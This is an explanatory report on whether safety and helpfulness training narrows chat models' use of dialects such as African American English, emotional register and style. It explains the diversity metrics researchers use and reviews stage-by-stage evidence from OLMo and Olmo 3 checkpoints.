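# Does safety and helpfulness training narrow the language of AI models? Evidence on dialect, emotion and style

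## What is the claim, and how are chat models trained to speak?

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that write text piece by piece using probabilities learned from an enormous amount of existing writing. Before release, companies train them further to make their answers helpful and safe. A number of researchers and many users hold that, as a side effect, this further training pushes the models towards one polite, even-tempered, standard way of writing and away from minority dialects and strong emotion.

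*DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the dialect half of the complaint with three customers asking about a late parcel. The Indian customer asks the company to "kindly do the needful and prepone the delivery" (bring it forward). The one from northern England thinks "summat were up wi' the courier". The Australian hopes to see the parcel "this arvo" (this afternoon). According to the paper, a current model understands all three but answers them in the same flattened Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools and institutions favour.

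Chat models can also answer African American English (AAE) in Standard English. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of a request for help with a money problem. In the AAE version, the user has a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies", explains that "the budget been canceled this month" and asks "Do y'all have any tips". The Standard English version differs only in using "keeps", "has been" and "you". OLMo-2-1B, a small model whose training stages are all public, answered both in Standard English.

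The researchers invented these messages, but real ones fare no better. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-3.5 texts by native speakers of ten varieties of English. Its replies kept 78% of the distinctive features of SAE, 16% of those of Indian English and 3% of those of AAE. Comprehension was part of the problem, since speakers of the less prestigious varieties rated GPT-3.5's understanding lower, but it is less of a problem now. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) report that Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, came close to a trained linguist at spotting five features of AAE grammar in recorded conversations. But when it had to write the next turn of the same conversations, it used less AAE than either of the other two set-ups in the comparison.

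### Dialect, register and the standard

A dialect is a variety of a language that a region or social group shares, with its own grammar, vocabulary and sounds. Linguists do not use the word to mean an inferior variety. De Timmerman and colleagues explain that AAE is systematic and rule-governed, and linguists have treated it as such since William Labov's 1972 work. In "he be walking to school", the unchanging "be" means that he walks to school regularly, whether or not he is on his way now. SAE has no such verb form and needs an adverb or a different tense to express this. Software that "corrects" the sentence to "he is walking to school" changes its meaning. Like other dialects, AAE varies by region, generation and setting.

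Fleisig and colleagues, following the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green, describe a standard language as an idealisation modelled on writing, which no real community speaks. Prestige sets SAE and Standard British English apart from other varieties. Sociolinguists use the term standard-language ideology for the belief that one variety is correct and the rest are errors. This belief could shape a model through the people who write and judge its training examples, even if nobody decided to exclude a dialect.

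Register is the way of writing that suits an occasion, so the same person writes differently to a landlord and to a brother. Affective register is the kind and strength of emotion in the writing, such as angry, playful, tender or flat. Lambert's (2026) textbook on the training methods described below, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two possible replies to someone panicking about a presentation. One tells the person to "stop overthinking it", and the other opens with "That sounds really stressful". Both are in Standard English, but they differ in warmth.

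Dialect and register are hard to separate in practice, because much of the written AAE that researchers can collect comes from tweets and other casual text. If a model answers a casual AAE message stiffly, the cause may be the AAE or the casualness. Kou and colleagues therefore also wrote every request in informal Standard English, and they found that further training weakened the models' tendency to match that style too.

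### From text predictor to assistant

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text. The result is a base model, which continues a prompt rather than answering it. Lambert gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fully trained model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

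A base model given the message about the sister and the theatre tickets may offer advice, but it may just as well add another paragraph of complaint or a string of replies from strangers, since web pages contain all of these. Its English depends on its training text and on how the prompt frames the exchange.

Alignment training covers everything after this point and usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next piece of text, but now from requests paired with good answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million. Other models, including GPT-4o, wrote most of those, so a model trained this way learns its style largely from other models. After SFT, OLMo-2-1B answered the theatre message with "I'm sorry to hear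 about your financial situation, but I'm here to help!" and a numbered list of tips.

Next comes preference training. A rater picks the better of two answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such judgements to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because each score covers the whole answer, nobody can tell from it alone whether the advice, the layout or the grammar raised the score.

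A reward model only approximates what people want, so a chat model optimised too heavily for its score can produce strange text that scores well. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those it had at the start of the stage. The parameter β sets the penalty's strength. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, which limits how far it can change to increase reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It trains the chat model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

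The tone of the reply to the theatre message changed after DPO. The situation now "presents a delicate balance", and the first recommended step was titled "Open Communication". One sample from a small model proves nothing by itself, but most people who have used a chatbot will recognise the style.

Many developers add a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model for passing an automatic check, such as whether its answer to a mathematics problem is correct. No program can check advice about a sister, so RLVR can affect the style of that reply only as a by-product. Kou and colleagues found that RLVR added little to the changes from earlier stages. Companies now use a growing share of their computing for RLVR. They also repeat and interleave the stages over many rounds and do not publish the full details for their leading models, so the best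 evidence on what each stage does comes from open models like OLMo and Tülu, which are smaller than the chatbots most people use.

Helpfulness and safety enter training mainly through the data, not in a separate stage. Lambert describes making models both helpful and harmless as an early and popular use of RLHF. Developers give raters written instructions about what makes an answer good. If they ask for a polite or professional tone, they also set a register, whatever their purpose. In some systems, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model does much of the judging, using written principles.

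The choice of prompts also matters. In the preference data for OLMo-2-7B and Tülu 3, fewer than 1% of the prompts contained recognisable AAE or Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), so raters had almost no chance to judge how a model should reply to people who write that way. Training data can also include refusal examples, which show the model declining a dangerous request, generally in calm and careful language. A model may use the same manner when it answers harmless requests that merely sound angry or crude.

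Toxicity filters, which score text for abuse, are another route. Developers can use them to clean training data or to block outputs. Painter and colleagues point to earlier findings that these filters flag dialect text disproportionately often. If developers filter the data before pretraining, this safety work removes some dialect text before alignment training begins, so comparing a base model with its chat version will not reveal the loss.

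### How the argument began

The dispute goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture that also ran on the forum LessWrong. It described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time to the question "are bugs real?", and strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number. The term came from image generation, where "mode collapse" means that a model produces only a few of the kinds of picture in its training data. The post's original title wrongly blamed RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* gave the correction, and OpenAI then disclosed that it had trained the model with a supervised method, FeedME, and had used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. In early 2023 *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* reported that the successor did not share the fixation on 97. Commenters objected that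 the test looked only at the spread of probabilities for the next word, and would miss a model whose stories all reach the same ending by different routes. Research papers soon adopted the term, among them *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024), and *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) finds it applied to a wide range of phenomena. That paper argues that AI safety should treat the loss of diversity as a central concern, and traces the loss to gaps in the data, to models that exaggerate whatever is common, and to alignment training. Researchers still disagree about how much each contributes. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) finds that disadvantages for dialect enter at every stage and warns against looking for a single source, whereas Kou and colleagues found a bias in the DPO step itself, which favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling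 over matching AAE or Singlish in all ten model families they traced.

### Four claims under one name

The claim that alignment training narrows language can mean any of four things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The most modest claim is that alignment training makes a model's answers to the same prompt vary less, so that a hundred stories written from one prompt resemble each other more than they would have before the training. Even this claim needs care, because a model can use a broad vocabulary and still convey essentially the same meaning each time, as Rios-Sialer points out.

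A different claim is that the average style has moved away from human writing. Complaints about "ChatGPTese", a term *Generative AI mode collapse* uses for outputs that all sound alike, often mix this claim with the claim that answers have become less varied. So do complaints about layout. Lambert contrasts an early model's one-sentence advice on sleeping better with a later style of answer that has a title, a stated goal and several lists. A preference for lists shifts the average style, but it may or may not come with less variety.

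A stronger claim is that outputs stop adapting to the user or the genre. People tend to adjust their speech towards the person they are talking to, and a writer who knows the genre uses rhyme only where it fits. A model could score well on the first measure by giving each of the three parcel customers ten quite different replies, yet still write all thirty in SAE.

The strongest claim is that the model can no longer produce a variety at all, even for a user who asks for it.

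The claim that alignment training suppresses a dialect or an emotion means that models have stopped adapting to the user or can no longer do so. A model can give repetitive answers and overuse bullet points and still reply in AAE to users who write in it.

A model may be able to use a dialect much more than it does by default, at least in the case of AAE. After DPO, OLMo-2-7B used AAE features in its ordinary replies at about 1% of the rate Kou and colleagues measured in authentic text. When they explicitly asked for AAE, it reached 57% of that rate, so it had kept much of its ability to produce these features. Asking it to "match my style", without naming a dialect, hardly increased its use of AAE. Counting features does not establish that the writing is good, however. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to imitate the user's style, native speakers found its replies more stereotyped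 than before, and they found GPT-4's imitations even more stereotyped. One Singaporean reader called an exaggerated piece of Singlish "slightly cringeworthy".

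## How is a narrowing of language measured?

Most tests of variety begin with repeated sampling. Researchers send a model the same prompt several times, often five to sixteen, and score how much the answers differ. The result depends on what counts as a difference. Suppose that someone writes "I'm exhausted. What should I do?" and a model gives these four answers:

- Go to bed early.
- Get some sleep soon.
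- Turn in before ten.
- Have an early night.

All four give the same advice but share almost no words, so the set scores as highly varied in wording and nearly uniform in meaning.

### Words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or word pieces, so "go to bed" is a 3-gram. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. The four answers contain 16 words and only "early" appears twice, so distinct-1 is 15/16, or 0.94. None of the 12 2-grams repeats, so distinct-2 is 1.

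Self-BLEU measures overlap instead. BLEU comes from machine translation and reflects how many of a text's n-grams, usually up to four words long, also appear in one or more reference texts. To get Self-BLEU, researchers score each answer against all the others and average the results, so a high value means repetition. In its basic form it is 0 for the four answers above, which share no two-word sequence. However, one exact copy elsewhere in the set gives an answer the maximum score of 1, so two different answers that appear twice each get the same Self-BLEU as one answer that appears four times.

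Distinct-n has trouble with length. Any long text reuses "the" and "to", so the ratio falls as answers grow, even if the writer's range stays the same. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for this by dividing by the number of different n-grams that random drawing would produce. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, give the formula as

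EAD = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1) / V)^T))

where U is the number of different n-grams, T is the total number and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. They average the result over n from 1 to 5. For short answers the denominator is almost exactly T, so EAD and distinct-n agree. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of the same length, the denominator is only about 31,600, which partly makes up for the repetition that length brings. The correction is rough because it assumes that every word is equally likely, and real writers use a few words very often.

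None of these scores depends on which words a model uses or what they mean. If a model replaced each Singlish expression with a different Standard English one, its distinct-n score might not change.

### Meaning

To compare meanings, researchers pass each answer through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, which researchers take to mean that the texts are unrelated. The average over all pairs of answers is the mean pairwise cosine similarity. Many papers subtract it from 1 to get a distance, so that a higher value means more varied answers.

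The Vendi score expresses variety as an effective number of different answers. For K answers, researchers put all the cosine similarities in a K × K matrix, with 1s on the diagonal, and divide every entry by K. They then compute the matrix's eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_K, which add up to 1 and show how far the answers spread over independent directions. The score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

It runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to K, when no two have anything in common.

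Suppose the model outputs "Go to bed early" twice and "Drink strong black coffee" twice, and the similarity between the two is 0. The eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0. The sum in the exponent is ln 2, so the Vendi score is 2. If the model outputs "Go to bed early" four times, the eigenvalues are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is 1. If every pair of the four paraphrases has a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.925, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.025, and the score is 1.42.

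| Set of four answers | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU | Mean cosine distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, four times | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two answers, twice each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Four paraphrases | 0.94 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.42 |

The paraphrases are the most varied set on every measure of words, but they score lower than the two repeated answers on both measures of meaning. The Vendi score can also distinguish sets that have the same mean distance. For example, four answers with a similarity of one third between every pair have the same mean distance as the two repeated answers, 0.67, but a higher Vendi score, 3.46. Both measures of meaning use the same embeddings, so Karouzos and colleagues do not treat agreement between them as independent confirmation.

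Word-based and meaning-based scores also disagree on text by human writers. For a benchmark called McDiv, crowd workers wrote five different continuations of a text, then chose one and paraphrased it five times. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports how well various scores separate the varied sets from the paraphrases. In one part of the benchmark, where the two kinds of set hardly differ in distinct-n, the best cut-off on distinct-n sorted 51% of them correctly, about the same as chance. Sentence embeddings sorted 76% to 85% correctly. Over the whole of McDiv, distinct-n sorted about 74% correctly, so word counts are usually some guide to variety in meaning, but they can fail completely.

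Embeddings can also miss differences in meaning. An embedding model may well place "Go to bed now" and "Don't go to bed yet" close together, though they give opposite advice on the same topic. Karouzos and colleagues therefore add a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which estimates the probability that one text implies or contradicts another. For each pair of answers, they subtract the probability of contradiction from that of implication. They then average over all pairs and subtract that average from 1. A score near 0 means that the answers imply each other, and a score above 1 means that on balance they conflict. Because such classifiers learn from single sentences, the researchers match sentences by their position in each answer. This could give a misleading score when two answers make the same points in a different order.

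A meaning-based score is also poorly suited to detecting the loss of a dialect. A reply in AAE and its SAE translation should get nearly the same vector, so a model could stop using AAE entirely without changing the score much.

### Style

Style embeddings are meant to give similar vectors to texts that sound alike, whatever they are about. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use one called StyleDistance to study fiction. They cut off human short stories partway through, have models continue them, and compare the results with the original human continuations. StyleDistance turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and these are averaged to give one vector per continuation. The across-story variance is the sum of the variances of all 768 coordinates. The researchers divide a model's across-story variance by the figure for the human continuations. A ratio below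 1 means that the model's stories differ from each other less in style than the human ones do.

Variance measures spread but not position. A model's stories could differ from each other as much as human stories do and still sound nothing like them. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) covers this by comparing two whole collections of sentences. It needs a similarity function k, which equals 1 for two identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

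MMD² = average k(h, h′) + average k(m, m′) − 2 × average k(h, m)

Here h and h′ are different human sentences, and m and m′ are different model sentences. If both collections come from the same distribution, two sentences from one collection are on average no more alike than a human sentence and a model sentence, and the result is about 0. Li and colleagues set k to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the cosine distance. They set σ separately for each comparison, using the median distance in the data, so small differences between two MMD values are weak evidence of a real difference.

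A large MMD does not show whether the model's range is too narrow, too wide or in a different place, so MMD and variance need to be used together. In the *Narrative Flattening* experiment, the base model had the lowest MMD of the four checkpoints (saved versions of the model), even though its variance was about six times the human level.

People can't interpret the 768 numbers directly, so it is hard to know what has narrowed. As a check, Li and colleagues recalculated the variance from simple features such as comma rate, mean word length and the share of function words like "of" and "the". The AI stories again varied less than the human stories on six of the seven features.

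Variety can also shrink within a single text. To measure this, the same researchers represent the meaning of each sentence as a vector and calculate the distance from each sentence to the next. They then divide the standard deviation of these distances by their mean to get the coefficient of variation. It is higher for a writer who stays on a subject and then jumps to another than for one who moves on in even steps. They also shuffle the sentences of each continuation 200 times and recalculate the coefficient, to confirm that it reflects the order of the sentences and not just which sentences the story contains.

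### Emotion

The usual measure of affective register is the share of sentences that an emotion classifier puts in each category. Li and colleagues took a classifier with 28 emotion labels, developed on Reddit comments, and retrained it on literary sentences labelled by GPT-5.5. They group sentences by the classifier's top label. Anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust count as conflict; confusion, curiosity, realisation and surprise count as surprise and curiosity; and neutral is a separate group. A continuation with 10 conflict sentences out of 50 has a conflict share of 20%. The researchers add the conflict share to the surprise and curiosity share and call the sum affective charge.

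This measures how often emotion appears but captures little of its strength, because a mildly annoyed sentence and a furious one each add one to the conflict count. A sentence-by-sentence classifier can also miss emotion that comes from context, such as a curt "Fine." at the end of a quarrel.

The classifier also makes many mistakes. It matched GPT-5.5's labels on 66% of 1,000 test sentences. It identified 79% of the neutral sentences but only about half of those in each of the two emotional groups. Agreement between GPT-5.5 and human annotators was 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier is accurate enough to compare broad groups over thousands of sentences, but not to judge the tone of one reply.

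### Dialect

Many researchers count how often grammatical features typical of a variety appear in the model's replies and report a rate, for example per thousand words. The standard reference for choosing features is the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), in which linguists rate how common each of 235 features is in dozens of varieties. Researchers need a baseline to interpret the rate, such as Kou and colleagues' figures for authentic African American English, because even fluent speakers do not use every feature in every sentence.

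Feature counts are easy to interpret because each one counts a particular construction. But some features are hard to find automatically. In "she happy" the feature is a missing "is", which a program must infer from the rest of the sentence. A reply may also give no occasion to use a feature. For example, the AAE habitual "be" describes habits, so it has no place in a reply that mentions none. Counts also leave out vocabulary and idiom.

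A dialect classifier learns from labelled examples, without needing a list of features. It uses grammar, spelling and vocabulary together to give the probability that a text belongs to a variety. However, it can also use anything else that separates the examples. If the AAE examples are tweets and the SAE examples are news reports, a high score for AAE may only mean that a text is casual. Testing the classifier on informal SAE shows whether this has happened.

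DiAlign, a method from Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compares regional corpora. It splits a text into all its overlapping sequences of two to five words, and discards those that contain names or consist only of very common words. It then looks up how frequent each remaining sequence g is in American and in British books, using Google's book collection. The evidence from one sequence is

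LR(g) = log₂(f_US(g) / f_UK(g))

A sequence has a positive LR if it is more common in American English and a negative LR if it is more common in British English. The method multiplies the size of the LR by a weight, |f_US − f_UK| / (f_US + f_UK), so that sequences about equally common in both countries add little to either total. It raises the weight by half if the sequence includes a word from a list of 1,813 matched pairs such as "elevator" and "lift". If "at the weekend" were four times as frequent in British books as in American ones, its LR would be −2 and its weight 0.6, so it would add 1.2 to the British total. The American score is the American total divided by the sum of both totals.

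DiAlign scores sequences of words, so it can pick up "the team are winning" or "at the weekend", which a list of single words would miss. It identified the right country for 93% of 1,500 short news passages, half from HuffPost and half from the BBC. The country labels came from the publisher, not readers, so some of the accuracy may reflect the house style of two newsrooms. A bigger limitation is that the American and British scores always add up to 1, so a message in Indian English or AAE still comes out as a mixture of the two. Extending the method would require a large reference corpus for each variety, and Google's book data has no separate corpus for AAE or Singlish.

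### Threats to validity

Answer length affects many measures besides distinct-n. In the fiction experiment, the base model's continuations had far fewer sentences than the human ones. Averages over a few sentences are noisy, which makes stories look more different from each other than they are. When Li and colleagues recalculated the style variance as if every continuation had eight sentences, the base model's figure fell from about 6 times the human level to 2.5 times. Khoriaty and colleagues instead cut all the answers to a prompt to the same length, but had to drop 111 of their 300 prompts because some answers were too short. Cutting also leaves only the openings of longer answers, where chatbots tend to put their stock phrases. A third option is to estimate the effect of length statistically and subtract it.

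Sampling temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words, so raising it makes answers more varied without any training. Measures based on word counts, such as distinct-n, are especially sensitive to it. In tests that Khoriaty and colleagues report, the correlation with temperature was 0.76 to 0.92 for distinct-n and 0.65 to 0.80 for measures based on sentence embeddings. Researchers can control for this by using the same settings for every model, then repeating the comparison at another temperature. Karouzos and colleagues ran everything at 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. The base model's semantic diversity was about 11% lower than at the recommended settings, a small gap compared with the differences they were studying. Li and colleagues used 1.2, so raw scores from the two papers are not comparable.

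Base and chat models also need different prompts. A base model receives plain text to continue, while a chat model receives an instruction inside a special format, so a difference between them could come from the prompt alone. Li and colleagues tested this by putting the same instruction, as ordinary text, in front of the story for the base model. For stories from *The New Yorker*, this reduced the base model's style variance from 3.0 to 0.7 times the human level without any training. It made almost no difference to style variance on two other collections of stories. The measure of jumps between sentences rose slightly for all three collections. A drop in style variety between a base model and its first chat version is therefore weak evidence that training narrowed the style, unless the base model was given the same instruction. Comparisons between later stages are safer because all the chat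 versions receive the prompt in the same form.

A model that writes broken sentences or makes a different mistake every time will score as diverse. For tasks with a checkable answer, Karouzos and colleagues therefore calculate diversity once for all answers and again for only the correct ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the base model's mean cosine distance was 0.41 over all its programs and 0.12 over the correct ones, so excluding the incorrect programs removed most of the apparent diversity. The 0.12 figure covers only problems that the model solved at least twice, which are probably the easier ones.

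For stories and advice, which have no correct answer to check, Khoriaty and colleagues propose a score that uses a separate base model. They measure how poorly this model predicts the last of several answers after processing the others, in bits per byte of text. They average this over different orderings of the answers and multiply it by a coherence term, which is low when the individual answers are improbable text. The term lowered the score of pure noise to 0.04 or 0.05, depending on the base model, compared with 0.26 or 0.19 for a coherent mix of three kinds of answer. But with the stronger base model, a scrambled version of such a mix scored 0.29, higher than the coherent one, so researchers still need to read samples of the output.

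Classifiers trained on standard prose may make more errors on some texts than on others. Li and colleagues argue that these errors can only make a difference in emotion look smaller, because the same classifier handles human and model text. In their simulation, a real gap of 20 percentage points would appear as about 10. But they measured the error rates on literary prose from outside the experiment, and their argument holds only if the classifier makes the same errors on model-written stories. Researchers can check this directly by having people label a sample from each source and calculating the error rates separately. For dialect, they can run the classifier on pairs of texts that have the same meaning and differ only in dialect. If it rates the AAE version of a calm message as angrier, that difference is a classifier error.

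Software can make paired texts by applying grammatical rules to standard sentences, but the rules can add more features than a speaker would use, or combine features that do not occur together. They also leave the topic and vocabulary of the original unchanged. A model that handles such text badly may only be reacting to its strangeness. Researchers can control for this by having native speakers write or correct the pairs, and by repeating the test on authentic material, such as the recorded conversations that De Timmerman and colleagues used.

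Comparing one model with many human authors is unfair to the model, because several thousand stories by different people will vary more than several thousand by any one person. Li and colleagues instead measured how much a model's own five continuations of the same story opening differed, and found that this variation also fell across training stages. Without human authors in the comparison, this method can show that training narrowed the model but not how the model compares with a person. For that, researchers would need several continuations of the same opening from each of many writers, as the McDiv workers produced for short texts.

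### What a causal claim needs

Measuring what alignment training does to language requires, at minimum, checkpoints from one model family before and after each training stage. Every checkpoint needs matched prompts and the same sampling settings, and the study needs a human baseline for the same task. Comparing ChatGPT with another company's base model cannot show the effect of alignment training, because the two also differ in size, pretraining data and much else.

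Li and colleagues come close to this. They follow one 32-billion-parameter OLMo model through its base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints, and every story opening they use comes with its human author's continuation. Karouzos and colleagues compare 13 checkpoints of the smaller Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks. They have no human baseline for variety, but unlike Li and colleagues, they include two versions of the model trained with the same sequence of methods on different data, and others that skipped SFT and DPO.

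Checkpoints can show at which stage a change happened, but not whether the algorithm, the training examples or the raters' preferences caused it, since a stage combines all of these. Differences between the two versions of Olmo 3 are also hard to attribute to a single cause, because one version's SFT stage started from the other's finished SFT checkpoint. To separate the causes, researchers have to retrain a model and change one factor at a time.

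The human baseline matters because a base model's writing can already differ from people's. Li and colleagues' base model wrote conflict into its *New Yorker* continuations more than twice as often as the human authors did. Somewhat less conflict would have brought it closer to human writing, and only a comparison with the human authors shows when a reduction has gone too far.

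## Does output become less varied as alignment training proceeds?

Output mostly does become less varied as alignment training proceeds. Researchers have followed two generations of open models, OLMo-2 and Olmo 3, through each stage of training, and both ended with much less varied answers than their base models gave. It is less clear how much harm this does, because part of the lost variety was wrong answers.

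Before these stage-by-stage studies, other work had already linked alignment training to less varied output. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared models after SFT with models that had also gone through RLHF. The RLHF models' answers were more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, which was trained on human feedback. Only the essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written alone, mainly because of the text the model contributed.

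*One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) used models to simulate a population of people. Aligned models generally showed less variety in their concepts than their less heavily trained counterparts, and no model matched the variety of real people. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found that base models did better than aligned ones at producing random numbers, playing games that reward unpredictability and writing original poems. None of these comparisons shows whether the training method or the training examples were responsible.

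### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the training method from that of the training examples, using 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both lines went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Six other models, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt, usually with 500 prompts per task. The 15 tasks range from school mathematics and programming to summaries, stories and questions about contested values. For Think, they removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers.

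The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's semantic diversity (the mean cosine distance between answers).

| Line of models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

The mean distance fell from 0.32 to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 out of a possible 16, so 16 answers from a final model to the same question amount to fewer than two distinct ones. The base model's answers were not very varied either.

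The losses behind these averages vary widely by task. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 53% of the base model's diversity on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and 63% on a test of predicting what a program outputs. DPO removed far less on open-ended tasks, where most of the loss came at SFT. SFT removed 49% and DPO 9% on story prompts, 65% and 11% on questions about contested values (PRISM), and 61% and 2% on a mixed set of user requests (WildBench). In both lines, the biggest drop on all three of these open-ended tasks came at SFT, and tone, emotion and dialect matter most in tasks of this kind.

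### Examples or method?

Think and Instruct used the same methods, which suggests that something else caused the gap between their 62% and 38% losses at SFT. Karouzos and colleagues point to the training examples. Think learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by two "teacher" models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's roughly 2.2 million examples came from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. SFT trains a model to reproduce its examples, so if both teachers answer a request in much the same way, the student sees few alternatives.

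The 38% is also a net figure. Instruct began SFT from Think's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model, so it started with most of the variety already gone. Training on the broader examples brought the average back up from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. The same method had narrowed the model with one set of examples and widened it with another. Both checkpoints are chat models, so a difference in prompt format between base and chat models cannot explain the gap. Instruct's checkpoint was the more varied on 13 of the 15 tasks. (Karouzos and colleagues write that the pattern held on all 15, but their own results show the reverse on WildBench and on IFEval, a test of following format instructions.)

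This is still an association. Instruct's examples differ from Think's in more than the number of teachers, because they leave out the reasoning and add practice in using software tools. The preference pairs for DPO differ too. Further training may also restore some variety to a narrowed model regardless of what the examples contain. Settling the question would require training the same base model twice on the same requests, once with answers from two teachers and once with answers from many. Karouzos and colleagues conclude in their abstract that data composition determines the collapse, but elsewhere they write that the two "co-vary", which fits the design better.

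The broader SFT examples seem to have delayed the loss of diversity more than prevented it, since both lines finished with about a third of the base model's diversity. The researchers suggest that Instruct still had variety to lose when it reached DPO, whereas Think's answers were already so similar that DPO had little difference between preferred and rejected ones to train on. They did not test this explanation separately.

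RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence that SFT and DPO are to blame than it appears, because the RL-Zero models also improved much less. They solved 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. GPT-4.1-mini preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. These models had barely become assistants, so they had less opportunity to narrow. The choice of reward may matter as well, since the RL-Zero model that learned from code tests kept 88% of the base model's diversity and the one that learned from format instructions kept 99%.

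Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning, to check whether the answers were alike simply because the models reason first. Diversity rose only slightly or fell on 12 tasks, but it roughly doubled on the three summary tasks, which contradicts the paper's statement that no task recovered. The summaries were also much worse, so some of the extra variety may have come from mistakes.

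### A test with predictions fixed in advance

In June 2026 Khoriaty and colleagues published a similar comparison for OLMo-2-7B. Before running the test, they recorded (pre-registered) their predictions that diversity would be lower after SFT than in the base model, lower after DPO than after SFT, and lower at the end than at the start. They sampled ten answers per prompt from each of the four checkpoints, at a temperature of 1.0, and scored diversity with their own prediction-based measure.

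| Prompt set | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| NoveltyBench (requests with many good answers) | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

The score fell at every stage on both sets. SFT accounted for about three quarters of the total drop on AlpacaEval and just under two thirds on NoveltyBench. DPO accounted for most of the rest, and RLVR for very little. Measures of word overlap and of meaning were consistent with the new score, prompt by prompt, so the result does not depend on one unfamiliar formula.

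The paper's text describes all three predicted declines as significant, but its table lists a p-value of 1.0 for the step from SFT to DPO on AlpacaEval, which would mean no evidence of a decline. The table entry is almost certainly an error, because the average drop was about two thirds as large as its typical variation between prompts, and a drop that large across 150 prompts is very unlikely to be chance.

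Some of the drop at SFT could come from the change of prompt format, as in the fiction experiment. The format change cannot explain the decline from SFT to DPO, which is smaller but appears on both prompt sets. That decline is therefore clearer evidence that preference training narrows a model's answers.

In both studies, variety fell substantially during SFT and changed little on average during the final reinforcement learning stage. The studies are not fully independent, though, because the Allen Institute for AI developed both families of models. A company with different data might get a different pattern.

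### More words and fewer meanings

On the story prompts, Think's word diversity (the length-corrected EAD score) rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final version, but its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Measuring only vocabulary would therefore suggest that alignment training made the model's writing more varied, even though the stories became more alike in content.

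Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as varied phrasing of the same content. For example, sixteen stories about a lighthouse keeper could each describe the sea in different words but all end with a letter from a lost daughter.

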